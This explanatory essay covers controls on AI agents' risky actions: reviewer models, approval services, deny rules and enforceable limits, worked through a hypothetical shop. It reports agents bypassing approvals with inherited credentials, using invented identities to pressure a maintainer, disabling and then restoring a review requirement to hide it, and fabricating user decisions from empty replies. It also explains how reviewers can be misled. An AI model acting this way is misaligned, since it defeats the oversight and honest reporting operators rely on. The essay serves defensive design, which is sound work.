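Better models still have this problem. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, had three copies of a model interpret a teammate's behavior in cooperative tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single copy was wrong 32% of the time and all three were wrong 16% of the time. With the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5, a single copy was wrong 11% of the time and all three were wrong 9% of the time, so when one copy was wrong, the other two usually were too. If the copies of Opus had made independent mistakes,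 all three would have been wrong about 0.15% of the time.

None of these studies tested approvals, where the overlap could be larger or smaller. Anthropic's tester study gives some direct evidence of how a person's mistakes overlap with a model's. The testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only six of the 116 that auto mode had allowed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have refused about 16 of those. The dangerous commands that the model missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

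Evidence also suggests that a second look by the same model can help. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct an error in their own text but corrected the same kind of error in someone else's. The models are older, and the tests included mathematics problems but not tool calls. Still, a separate reviewer may catch mistakes that the agent knew enough to avoid, especially since the reviewer has no task of its own to finish.

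Giving the reviewer different information from the agent may do more to prevent shared mistakes than using a model from a different company. Caper's reviewer caught hidden deletions because it received a list of changed files that the agent didn't have when it proposed the command. The reviewer also has to be capable enough to use that information. When Wu and colleagues gave the report of the command's effects to a weaker model, false alarms fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm didn't fall.

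### An unavoidable check with an uncertain verdict

A company can make the reviewer impossible to skip. The service that deletes customer records can block any deletion that a reviewer model hasn't approved, just as it can require an employee's approval. In Codex, the sandbox blocks any action that needs to leave it until someone approves. This guarantee is structural under the usual assumptions, but it covers only actions that the sandbox would otherwise stop.

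By default, auto mode lets edits inside the project and commands on a narrow allow list skip the reviewer. Anthropic warns that an allow-list rule can let a command with a destructive option run unreviewed. A setting suspends these rules and sends nearly all shell commands to the reviewer, which delays each one.

The verdict is still probabilistic. Sharma and colleagues gave auto mode the same questions in three separate runs, and the verdicts from any two runs matched on only 95.4% to 95.9% of them. The reviewer might correctly block a deletion once and later allow the same one.

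Both developers acknowledge that a second agent's approval doesn't guarantee safety. Anthropic writes that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classification. OpenAI describes Auto-review as "not a deterministic security guarantee", and its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is working on fixes, but Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide such guarantees. They add that Auto-review isn't a defense against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

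Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before it consults the reviewer. No consent or argument can override that rule. But like PocketOS's rule about git, a deny rule covers only particular tools and commands, so the agent may be able to cause the same effect in another way.

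## Keeping agents from going around an approval step

When a deny rule, a person or a reviewer model refuses an action, the agent still has its task to finish. Developers commonly train agents on many tasks, rewarding the attempts that succeed. Most error messages in those tasks are about ordinary obstacles, such as a missing program or a moved file, and the agent earns the reward by trying something else. A refusal also reaches the model as a line of text reporting that a command didn't work. Unless training has taught the model to treat refusals differently from ordinary errors, it may respond to "not permitted" much as it does to "file not found".

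Suppose that in training a finished task earns one point, and stopping to report a refusal earns *s* points. A workaround finishes the task with probability *q*, and the developer's checks catch it with probability *d* and deduct *c* points. The workaround then earns more on average whenever

*q* − *dc* > *s*.

If an agent gets no credit for stopping and nobody catches workarounds, then even an agent with no hostile aim does better by trying a workaround than by stopping, even if the workaround succeeds only one time in a hundred. The developer can correct this by catching more workarounds or giving more credit for stopping, but with too much credit for stopping, the agent will give up on tasks it could have finished.

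Agents' behavior when blocked fits this explanation. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with a barrier that no legitimate repair could remove. Every unsafe request in those runs came after the agent had gathered enough evidence to conclude that it was blocked. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the AI research organization Transluce, studied real coding sessions and found that agents often described disabling a check as "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they considered their change minor.

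### Kinds of avoidance

Agents have got around approval steps, or tried to, in six main ways:

- The agent causes the same effect through a tool or program that doesn't require approval.
- It uses a credential that someone issued for another purpose.
- It treats approval of one action as permission for a later or larger one.
- It hands the task to another agent with wider permissions.
- It disables, skips or loosens the check.
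- It puts pressure on the person who decides.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 incident at Amazon. The company's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the two-person approval required for production changes. An AWS service in mainland China went down for about thirteen hours.

The newest way for an agent to get around an approval step is to pressure the person who approves. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a model in a July 2026 AISI test invented identities and used them to pressure an open-source project's maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

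### How often it happens

Nobody has measured an overall rate for all of this, and the published percentages are shares of different things. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and found 6,623 reported failures. Their percentages are shares of those failures, whereas Transluce counted sessions and AISI counted test runs.

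| Frequency | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% of reported failures (276) | The agent took a consequential action without asking for confirmation | Mittal and colleagues |
| 1.3% of reported failures (88) | The agent bypassed or disabled a safety or security control | Mittal and colleagues |
| 11.5% of reported failures (763) | The agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user | Mittal and colleagues |
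| 0.6% of reported failures (42) | The agent went too far in delegating to other agents, for example by giving them excessive permissions | Mittal and colleagues |
| 1.9% of 4,990 public coding sessions | The agent severely weakened monitoring or review without permission | Transluce |
| 3.3% to 18.0% of blocked runs, for four models | The agent made an unsafe request when it had no tool for handing the task back | *Knowing When to Stop* |
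| 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs | The agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | AISI |

The Reddit figures don't measure how common each failure is, because people choose what to post. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how often they had experienced each failure and how often it appeared on Reddit. Bypassed controls make up only 1.3% of the failures reported on Reddit, yet 5 of the 17 people asked about them had experienced one. With so few people, the true share could be from about 13% to 53%. The survey also covers only failures that people noticed, and participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice.

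Transluce's 1.9% is closer to a measure of how often the behavior occurs. The sessions came from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions by open-source developers, and a model judged each one. To count as severe, the behavior had to either be blatant and persistent or have serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. Almost half of the roughly 95 severe cases came from one user, whose sessions contained explicit rules about code review, so the rate for everyone else may be nearer 1%. But many sessions had no review for the agent to weaken, so a team with strict review rules could see a rate well above 1.9%. Among 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate was 0.0%.

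In the blocked runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, at 18.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5 were all between 3% and 5%. These rates apply only to tasks with a barrier, so they would greatly overstate the risk in a job where the agent is rarely refused.

AISI's figure comes from the most permissive conditions. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI used in 43 runs overall. AISI had allowed internet access, switched off some safety filters, and misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed to have no permitted solution. In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold report Anthropic's response that the test had set no specific restrictions on the models' internet use. However, AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the misconfigured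 tasks do not fully explain the behavior.

### Building an approval step that holds

The protected system, not the agent's harness, has to enforce the approval. For the support agent, this is the job of the separate deletion service, which holds the only credential able to delete records. A new script or a second agent then needs the same approval, and changing the harness's settings doesn't remove that requirement.

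*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents behind an enforcing gate of this kind. The agents tried to cross it in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked every attempt. All five involved the coding agent OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. In one run, the agent sent seven requests, two of them with a credential attached, before it reported that the action needed confirmation. But a gate protects only what lies behind it, and an agent that can close the company's hosting account can destroy the records without sending the database any commands.

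The agent must also never hold the approver's credential, because it could then approve its own requests. This is easy to get wrong when an agent runs on an employee's computer, where the employee is usually logged in to everything. If the employee approves deletions on a web page and the agent can operate the browser, the agent can approve them too. Requiring approval on a separate device, or with a physical security key that someone has to touch, prevents this. It doesn't stop the agent from using an administrator password that someone forgot to remove from another system, so the agent's other credentials still need narrow limits.

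The service should limit each approval to one exact action, accept it only once, and make it expire soon. An agent with permission to delete 35 records then can't use it to delete a 36th, or use today's permission next week. An agent can still split a large deletion into small requests that each look harmless, such as 400 requests to delete one record each, so the service should add up related requests and show the approver the total. Exact approvals also produce more prompts, so it makes sense to reserve them for actions with serious consequences.

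The approver should see the protected system's preview of the action's effect, not the agent's own summary. The service should also verify who is making the request and accept answers only from named approvers, so that support from invented colleagues doesn't count as approval. AISI writes that in several of its cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". An accurate preview makes deception harder, but a person can still be persuaded or overlook what the screen shows. Limiting repeat requests at least prevents an agent from wearing the approver down.

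Changing the rules on which actions need approval, who can give it and how long it lasts must require a permission the agent doesn't have. In one session that Transluce describes, an agent removed a review requirement, merged its own code and then restored the requirement, so anyone who checked the settings afterward would have found them in order. Without that permission, the agent couldn't have removed the requirement. The approval service's code needs the same protection from coding agents. People can still relax the rules for convenience, as many users do when they switch off approval prompts.

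Finally, an action must stay blocked until someone approves it. If the approver is away, the request expires, and if the approval service fails, the database refuses the deletion, so the agent gains nothing by waiting or by overloading the service. A blank reply must also count as no answer. In another of Transluce's sessions, a broken tool returned sixteen empty replies to an agent's questions, and the agent recorded a specific decision by the user for each one. The drawback is that an unanswered request leaves the agent stuck, which is when it is most likely to look for a workaround.

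### One approval from request to execution

An employee asks the support agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent finds 38 that it considers duplicates.

1. At 2:00 p.m., the agent sends the deletion service the 38 record numbers. Its credential lets it submit requests and read their status, but not approve or carry them out.
2. The service looks up the records and stores a fingerprint of the request. This is a short code calculated from the operation, the record numbers and the records' current contents, so a change to any of them produces a different code.
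3. An approver opens the request on a separate device and reads "permanently delete 38 customer records from production; 3 have open orders". The agent's explanation appears below, labeled as the agent's.
4. At 2:06, the approver refuses because of the open orders. The service sends the agent the reason and two permitted next steps, which are to submit a different request or hand the task back.
5. At 2:08, the agent requests deletion of the other 35 records. The approver checks them and approves at 2:10. The service ties the approval to the new request's fingerprint and makes it valid for one use until 2:20.
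6. At 2:11, the service recalculates the fingerprint. If it still matches, the service marks the approval as used and deletes the records in one transaction, which means that the database makes both changes or neither.

The second fingerprint detects changes to the data after someone approves the deletion. If a customer's order had changed one of the 35 records at 2:10, the fingerprints would have differed and the service would have requested approval again. The transaction ensures that if two copies of the agent submit the same approval at once, only one can use it. If nobody had answered by a set deadline, such as 2:30, the service would have dropped the request.

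The agent might also ask for the three refused records again the next day, with a new explanation. The approver may then be a different person who doesn't know about the refusal, so the service should show it alongside any later request for the same records.

This procedure can still delete the wrong records. One of the 35 might belong to a different customer with the same name, and the approver might miss it. The design ensures that the service deletes exactly what the approver approved, so the remaining risk on this route is that the approver decides badly.

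### Training agents to accept a refusal

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft set of rules for the company's own models, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The code should guide model development in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so there is no evidence of how well the rule works.

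In the earlier calculation, training on such a rule would make stopping worth more than a successful workaround, which addresses the likely cause of the problem. But the model would still have to recognize when an error message is a refusal, and when the next route it is considering leads to the effect someone refused to allow.

Current products rely partly on instructions, such as auto mode's message telling the agent to find a safer way after a refusal. This helps if the agent was about to delete a folder and could move it instead. It is also slightly risky, because the agent may treat another way of deleting the folder as safer. A better message would name the effect that was refused, forbid causing it by any method, and tell the agent to report back if it can't finish the task without it.

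Giving an agent an easy, legitimate way to hand over a task it can't complete seems to help a lot. In *Knowing When to Stop*, agents in some runs had a tool for this, and only 29 of those runs contained an unsafe request, 24 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and five with Claude Haiku 4.5. A company can add such a tool without retraining the model.

Training and instructions can therefore make workarounds less likely but can't rule them out. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping), because models with alignment training hadn't seemed to need such instructions before. Even a low rate of attempted workarounds adds up over many refusals. If an agent tries to get around 4% of refusals and meets 50 independent refusals a week, it has about an 87% chance of making at least one attempt that week.

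An agent's attempts to go around an approval step fail where the administrator has blocked the route. Training is most valuable for routes the administrator hasn't found, because an agent trained to stop when someone refuses an action is less likely to find them.

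## Choosing a control for each action

An approval service like the one for deletions takes time to build and uses up people's attention, so a company can't put one in front of everything an agent does. Four questions about each action, asked in this order, usually show which control it needs:

1. Does the agent need the action at all? If not, the administrator removes it.
2. Can someone state the forbidden cases so that software can recognize them? If so, the system that carries out the action refuses those cases.
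3. Can people undo the effect, and will they notice a mistake in time to do so? If so, a log and a delay may be enough for the cases that no rule covers.
4. How often will the agent attempt the action, and what does one failure cost? The answer determines whether a person or a reviewer model should check the remaining cases, or whether an instruction is enough.

The order matters because each step leaves fewer cases for the weaker controls to handle. For example, if the agent has no way to request a deletion, a reviewer model can't wrongly approve one.

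Agents often have more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and can write to a computer's whole file system. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, it deletes the logs. The agent could have installed patches without the ability to delete logs. The guidance also suggests looking for other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping steps that have little value.

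When an agent needs an action but the company can't accept any remaining risk of prompt injection, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises that the task "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models), as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports.

### Rules that software can enforce

Software can enforce "no payment above $500" because every payment request contains the amount, but it can't enforce "nothing the customer would object to". In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a runtime monitor can enforce. A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program's steps and stops it before it breaks a rule. Examples include a database server that checks an account's rights and a harness that checks tool calls.

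A runtime monitor knows only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do. It can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- Each run of the program either breaks the rule or doesn't, whatever happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties. Roughly, they require that some definite bad thing never happens.

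One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block every attempt to send. Similarly, once a support agent has opened a customer's record, a monitor could block its emails to anyone but that customer.

Schneider contrasts this with a guarantee that every customer who pays will receive the service. A seller who hasn't provided it yet might still do so at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the seller has broken the rule. Stopping the seller wouldn't produce the service either. A monitor can at most prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything else before providing the service. Similarly, software can enforce "don't close a complaint before answering it" but not "answer every complaint". Adding a 24-hour deadline makes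 a violation easy to recognize, but the monitor still can't prevent it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

Other rules require a comparison between runs. Suppose a company wants no reply to reveal whether a given person has an account. Whether a reply reveals this depends on what the agent would have written if the account didn't exist, which the monitor can't see. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as always sending the same text. Schneider points out that a stricter rule also guarantees the original one but may block acceptable actions; the strictest possible rule blocks every action.

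The more basic problem with "nothing the customer would object to" is that the monitor needs a test that software can compute from the agent's steps, and those steps don't contain the customer's wishes. This is true even though the rule looks like a safety property, since it forbids a definite bad thing. If two customers with two open orders each write "cancel my order", canceling the newer one may be right for one customer and wrong for the other, although the tool calls look the same. A model can guess what each customer meant, but then the control is probabilistic. People have trouble with this too, as Pochampally's test of ambiguous instructions showed.

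Even a rule that software can compute covers only the actions in its definition. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and the rule has to include them all. A $500 limit on payments doesn't limit store credit unless the rule includes store credit too. Ten payments of $499 also comply with the limit, so the monitor should add up the payments to each customer.

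### Time to notice and cost of failure

For cases that no rule covers, the company should compare how long it can undo an action with how long people take to notice a mistake. If it can restore a deleted account for 30 days and customers usually complain within a week, it can reverse most wrong deletions. If only a yearly audit would reveal them, it would find most of them too late to restore the accounts.

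The expected loss per year from an action is

attempts × share that are harmful × share of those that the controls miss × cost of one failure.

Who should check an action depends partly on how often the action occurs and how much harm a failure would do. People are expensive and lose concentration when they see many requests, so it makes sense to save them for rare actions whose failures would be serious. A reviewer model suits frequent actions where each failure is tolerable. If failures are both rare and minor, an instruction and a log are probably enough.

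A company shouldn't choose a control by expected cost alone when an action could cause a loss it wouldn't survive. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $50 million has an expected cost of only $5,000, but a small company needs a control that rules out that loss, even if the control costs more than $5,000.

The formula also assumes the company knows how many attempts there will be, but if outsiders can trigger the action, they choose the number. For example, anyone can open a chat and ask for a refund, and a program can do it thousands of times. In that case, a limit on the total loss protects the company better than a low failure rate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* similarly asks the US government to explore "risk-budget mechanisms", which would limit the risk an agent accumulates over a long task.

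### Four actions of a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop has an agent that can read customer records, send email, issue refunds and delete accounts. Each year it handles 100,000 conversations and sends one email in each. It also issues 5,000 refunds and receives 500 requests to delete an account. These volumes and the costs below are invented.

The agent has to read records in almost every conversation, so approval by a person is impractical. But software can recognize the forbidden case, reading another customer's record. The shop's login system identifies the customer, and the database returns only that customer's records, through a read-only account. Nobody can undo a leak, which is a strong reason to enforce this rule in software instead of writing it in the prompt. The remaining failure is that someone logs in with a stolen password and sees one customer's data.

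The database has to check the customer's identity on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives a fictional example of a company that checks its support agent's permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses the stored permissions to reach account functions, and then moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds. So the shop should also use a separate credential for refunds.

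Software can control who receives an email but not what the email means. The mail service takes the address from the customer's account, and the agent can't supply another address or change the one on file. Each conversation starts with an empty context, so the agent has no other customer's data to include by mistake. The agent could still promise something the shop doesn't offer, and the shop can't take back an email. An instruction forbids such promises, and a reviewer model checks each email before it goes out.

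Suppose the shop sends 100,000 emails a year, and one in 1,000 still contains a false promise that costs $50 to honor. With no reviewer, the shop would have 100 failures a year, costing $5,000. If the reviewer misses 17% of them, as auto mode did with overreaching actions in Anthropic's March test, 17 get through and cost $850. At auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the reviewer would also hold back about 400 harmless emails, or one or two per working day, which an employee could easily check. Having employees read every email for 30 seconds would take more than 800 hours. The reviewer is the better choice here, even if its miss rate on emails turns out to be several times higher than on code.

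Refunds need a mixture of controls. The payment service can check that a refund doesn't exceed what the customer paid for the order, less any earlier refunds, and it can send the money only to the original payment method. It can't check whether the customer deserves a refund, because that may depend on facts such as whether a lamp arrived broken. The shop lets the agent decide on refunds up to $100, with a reviewer model checking each decision, and sends larger ones to an employee. Once the day's automatic refunds reach $1,000, all further refunds that day also go to an employee.

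Someone may still find a story that reliably persuades both the agent and the reviewer. If they start on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday morning, the shop loses at most $4,000, because the daily limit applies to parts of four calendar days. A flood of false claims would also use up the limit and make honest customers wait, but that is much cheaper than having no limit.

The agent can pass a customer's deletion request to a separate service instead of deleting the account itself. The service sends a confirmation link to the customer's registered email address, closes the account when the customer clicks it, and erases the data 30 days later. The agent never sees the link. Customers are better approvers here than employees because they know whether they want to close the account. An employee checks only accounts with open orders or store credit. Someone who has broken into a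 customer's email could confirm a false request, and the loss would become permanent if the customer didn't notice within 30 days.

| Action | Control | What can still go wrong | Cost of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read records | The database returns only the logged-in customer's records | Someone logs in with a stolen password | One customer's private data, with no way to undo the leak |
| Send email | Fixed recipient, an instruction and a reviewer model | The agent makes a false promise and the reviewer misses it | About $50 |
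| Issue refunds | Enforced limits, a reviewer model up to $100 and an employee above that | A false story persuades the agent and the reviewer | Up to $100, and up to $1,000 a day in automatic refunds |
| Delete accounts | A separate service, the customer's confirmation and a 30-day delay | Someone confirms from the customer's stolen email account | One customer's account and order history |

The enforced limits work only if certain assumptions hold, and the administrator has to check these for any barrier. For example, if the agent could change the address on a customer's account, the fixed recipient and the confirmation link would give almost no protection.

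### When two controls fail together

The shop uses an instruction and a reviewer model for both emails and refunds. To see what such a pair is worth, suppose that the agent faces 1,000 tasks that tempt it to take a forbidden action, and that with the instruction it attempts the action in 4% of them, or 40. If the reviewer misses 17% of those attempts, about seven succeed:

0.04 × 0.17 = 0.0068, or 0.68%.

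This figure is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different tests and nobody measured the two controls together. The 4% is the best result for a written list of permitted tools in Uppala's experiment, and the 17% comes from real actions by coding agents.

The multiplication also assumes that the controls fail independently. The correct calculation is

chance that both fail = chance that the instruction fails × chance that the reviewer misses the action, given that the instruction has failed.

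If the reviewer misses every case in which the agent ignores the instruction, all 40 attempts succeed and the combined failure rate is 4%, the same as without a reviewer. This can happen even though the reviewer misses only 17% of dangerous actions overall. At the other extreme, it could catch all 40.

Some overlap is likely because the same vague request can mislead both models. When Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, it allowed 81% of the actions that went too far. At that rate, about 32 of the 40 attempts would succeed, which is close to the worst case. A company can find out where its own agent falls in this range by testing the reviewer on actions that the agent attempted despite the instruction. Testing it on a general set of dangerous actions would only give the 17%.

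Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If two reviewers each block 0.4% of harmless actions and either can stop an action, together they block up to 0.8%.

Enforced limits combine more simply. Schneider shows that monitors used together enforce all their rules at once, so a limit on the amount and a limit on the recipient both hold. Enforced limits also cap the loss from each failure of the other controls. If an undeserved refund can be at most $100, seven failures cost the shop at most $700 and 40 at most $4,000. The shop can budget for $4,000 without knowing how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

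### What official guidance recommends

The joint guidance issued in May 2026 by agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that organizations classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, which is close to the last two questions in the procedure above. Under the guidance, the people who design or operate the system, rather than the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

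The guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and human approval as well for high stakes. It gives no failure rates for either kind of approval. Agreement between agents may provide less assurance than it seems to, since models tend to make the same mistakes. But the guidance also recommends overlapping layers of different kinds, which should help more than extra copies of the same reviewer.

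The NCSC helped write the joint guidance, then published its own interim advice on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unsanctioned actions. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The advice tells organizations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they will accept, then choose controls to match. Turner gives the details in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Agents should always run in a sandbox, with network access denied by default where possible. Organizations should write down the "red lines" an agent must not cross, but they should "not rely on prompting alone". Higher-risk uses need both human oversight and technically enforced controls, and someone must always be able to halt the agent immediately. The NCSC also suggests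 running early experiments during office hours, when more people can watch.

These two documents differ most on risky work. Read literally, the joint guidance would probably keep the shop's agent away from customer records, because they are sensitive. The August advice would allow the agent to use them if the controls are strong enough. The difference may be smaller in practice, because the shop could argue that capping refunds and delaying deletions makes them low-risk. That argument would be hard to make for reading private data, since a leak is permanent.

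The US standards agency NIST hasn't yet published detailed controls for agents. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on October 20, 2026, still lists its guidelines for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed. So far, the project has released a concept paper that describes all the planned guidelines, and a draft outline of the one for predictive AI, which covers a different use. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general.)

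NIST has also published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes public comments on agent security. The commenters widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting to agents. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists their most common requests, which include a deterministic enforcement layer, monitoring that can reverse actions, and human oversight that depends on risk. These are the commenters' views, not NIST's recommendations.

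### How far to insist on prevention

People who secure agents disagree about how much to rely on enforced barriers. One side holds that barriers must come first because attackers can keep trying indefinitely with little effort. At a combined failure rate of 0.68%, an attacker needs about 150 independent attempts on average to succeed once, which a program can make in an afternoon. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* supports this side. It argues that an injected agent may do whatever an attacker with direct access to its tools could do, so designers should focus on safeguards outside the model that limit its actions. According to Greenberg, the NCSC wrote in earlier guidance that an agent is not ready for deployment if people can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

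Strict barriers make agents less useful, but the size of the loss varies a lot. In the ToolFence experiments, CaMeL made agents much less useful, while ToolFence itself made little difference. A barrier that closely fits the job can preserve most of an agent's usefulness, although someone has to tailor it to that job.

Strict barriers might also drive people to tools that the company hasn't approved. If the shop's agent couldn't look up orders, employees might paste customer records into a personal chatbot account, where none of the shop's limits apply. This is plausible, and the closest evidence is that many Claude Code users switch off permission checks, which suggests that people remove controls that slow them down. But unlike repeated approval prompts, a missing permission doesn't interrupt people whose work never uses it. The objection therefore applies mainly to barriers that block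 necessary work, and the procedure avoids most of those because its first step is to identify what the agent needs.

The best objection to barriers is that they can't express intent. No rule that software can compute will separate deserved refunds from undeserved ones, so a company could prevent every undeserved refund only by stopping its agent from issuing any. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, told NIST that securing agents effectively takes both deterministic measures and defenses based on reasoning. Anthropic warned NIST about locking in particular designs before the field knows which work best, and about slowing adoption. Anthropic benefits from fast adoption because it sells agents, but its worry about fixed designs is reasonable, since developers still change their reviewer models every few months. That worry is also compatible with Anthropic's advice to remove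 a capability in doubtful cases, because a company can choose strict barriers without a regulator prescribing their design.

Barriers should come first, mainly to limit the worst outcome, and they don't have to prevent every mistake. The shop can let a model judge small refunds because the daily limit keeps its mistakes affordable. Without that limit, the owner couldn't work out the possible loss from the failure rate alone, whether 0.68% or 4%, because anyone with access to the chat could keep asking for refunds.
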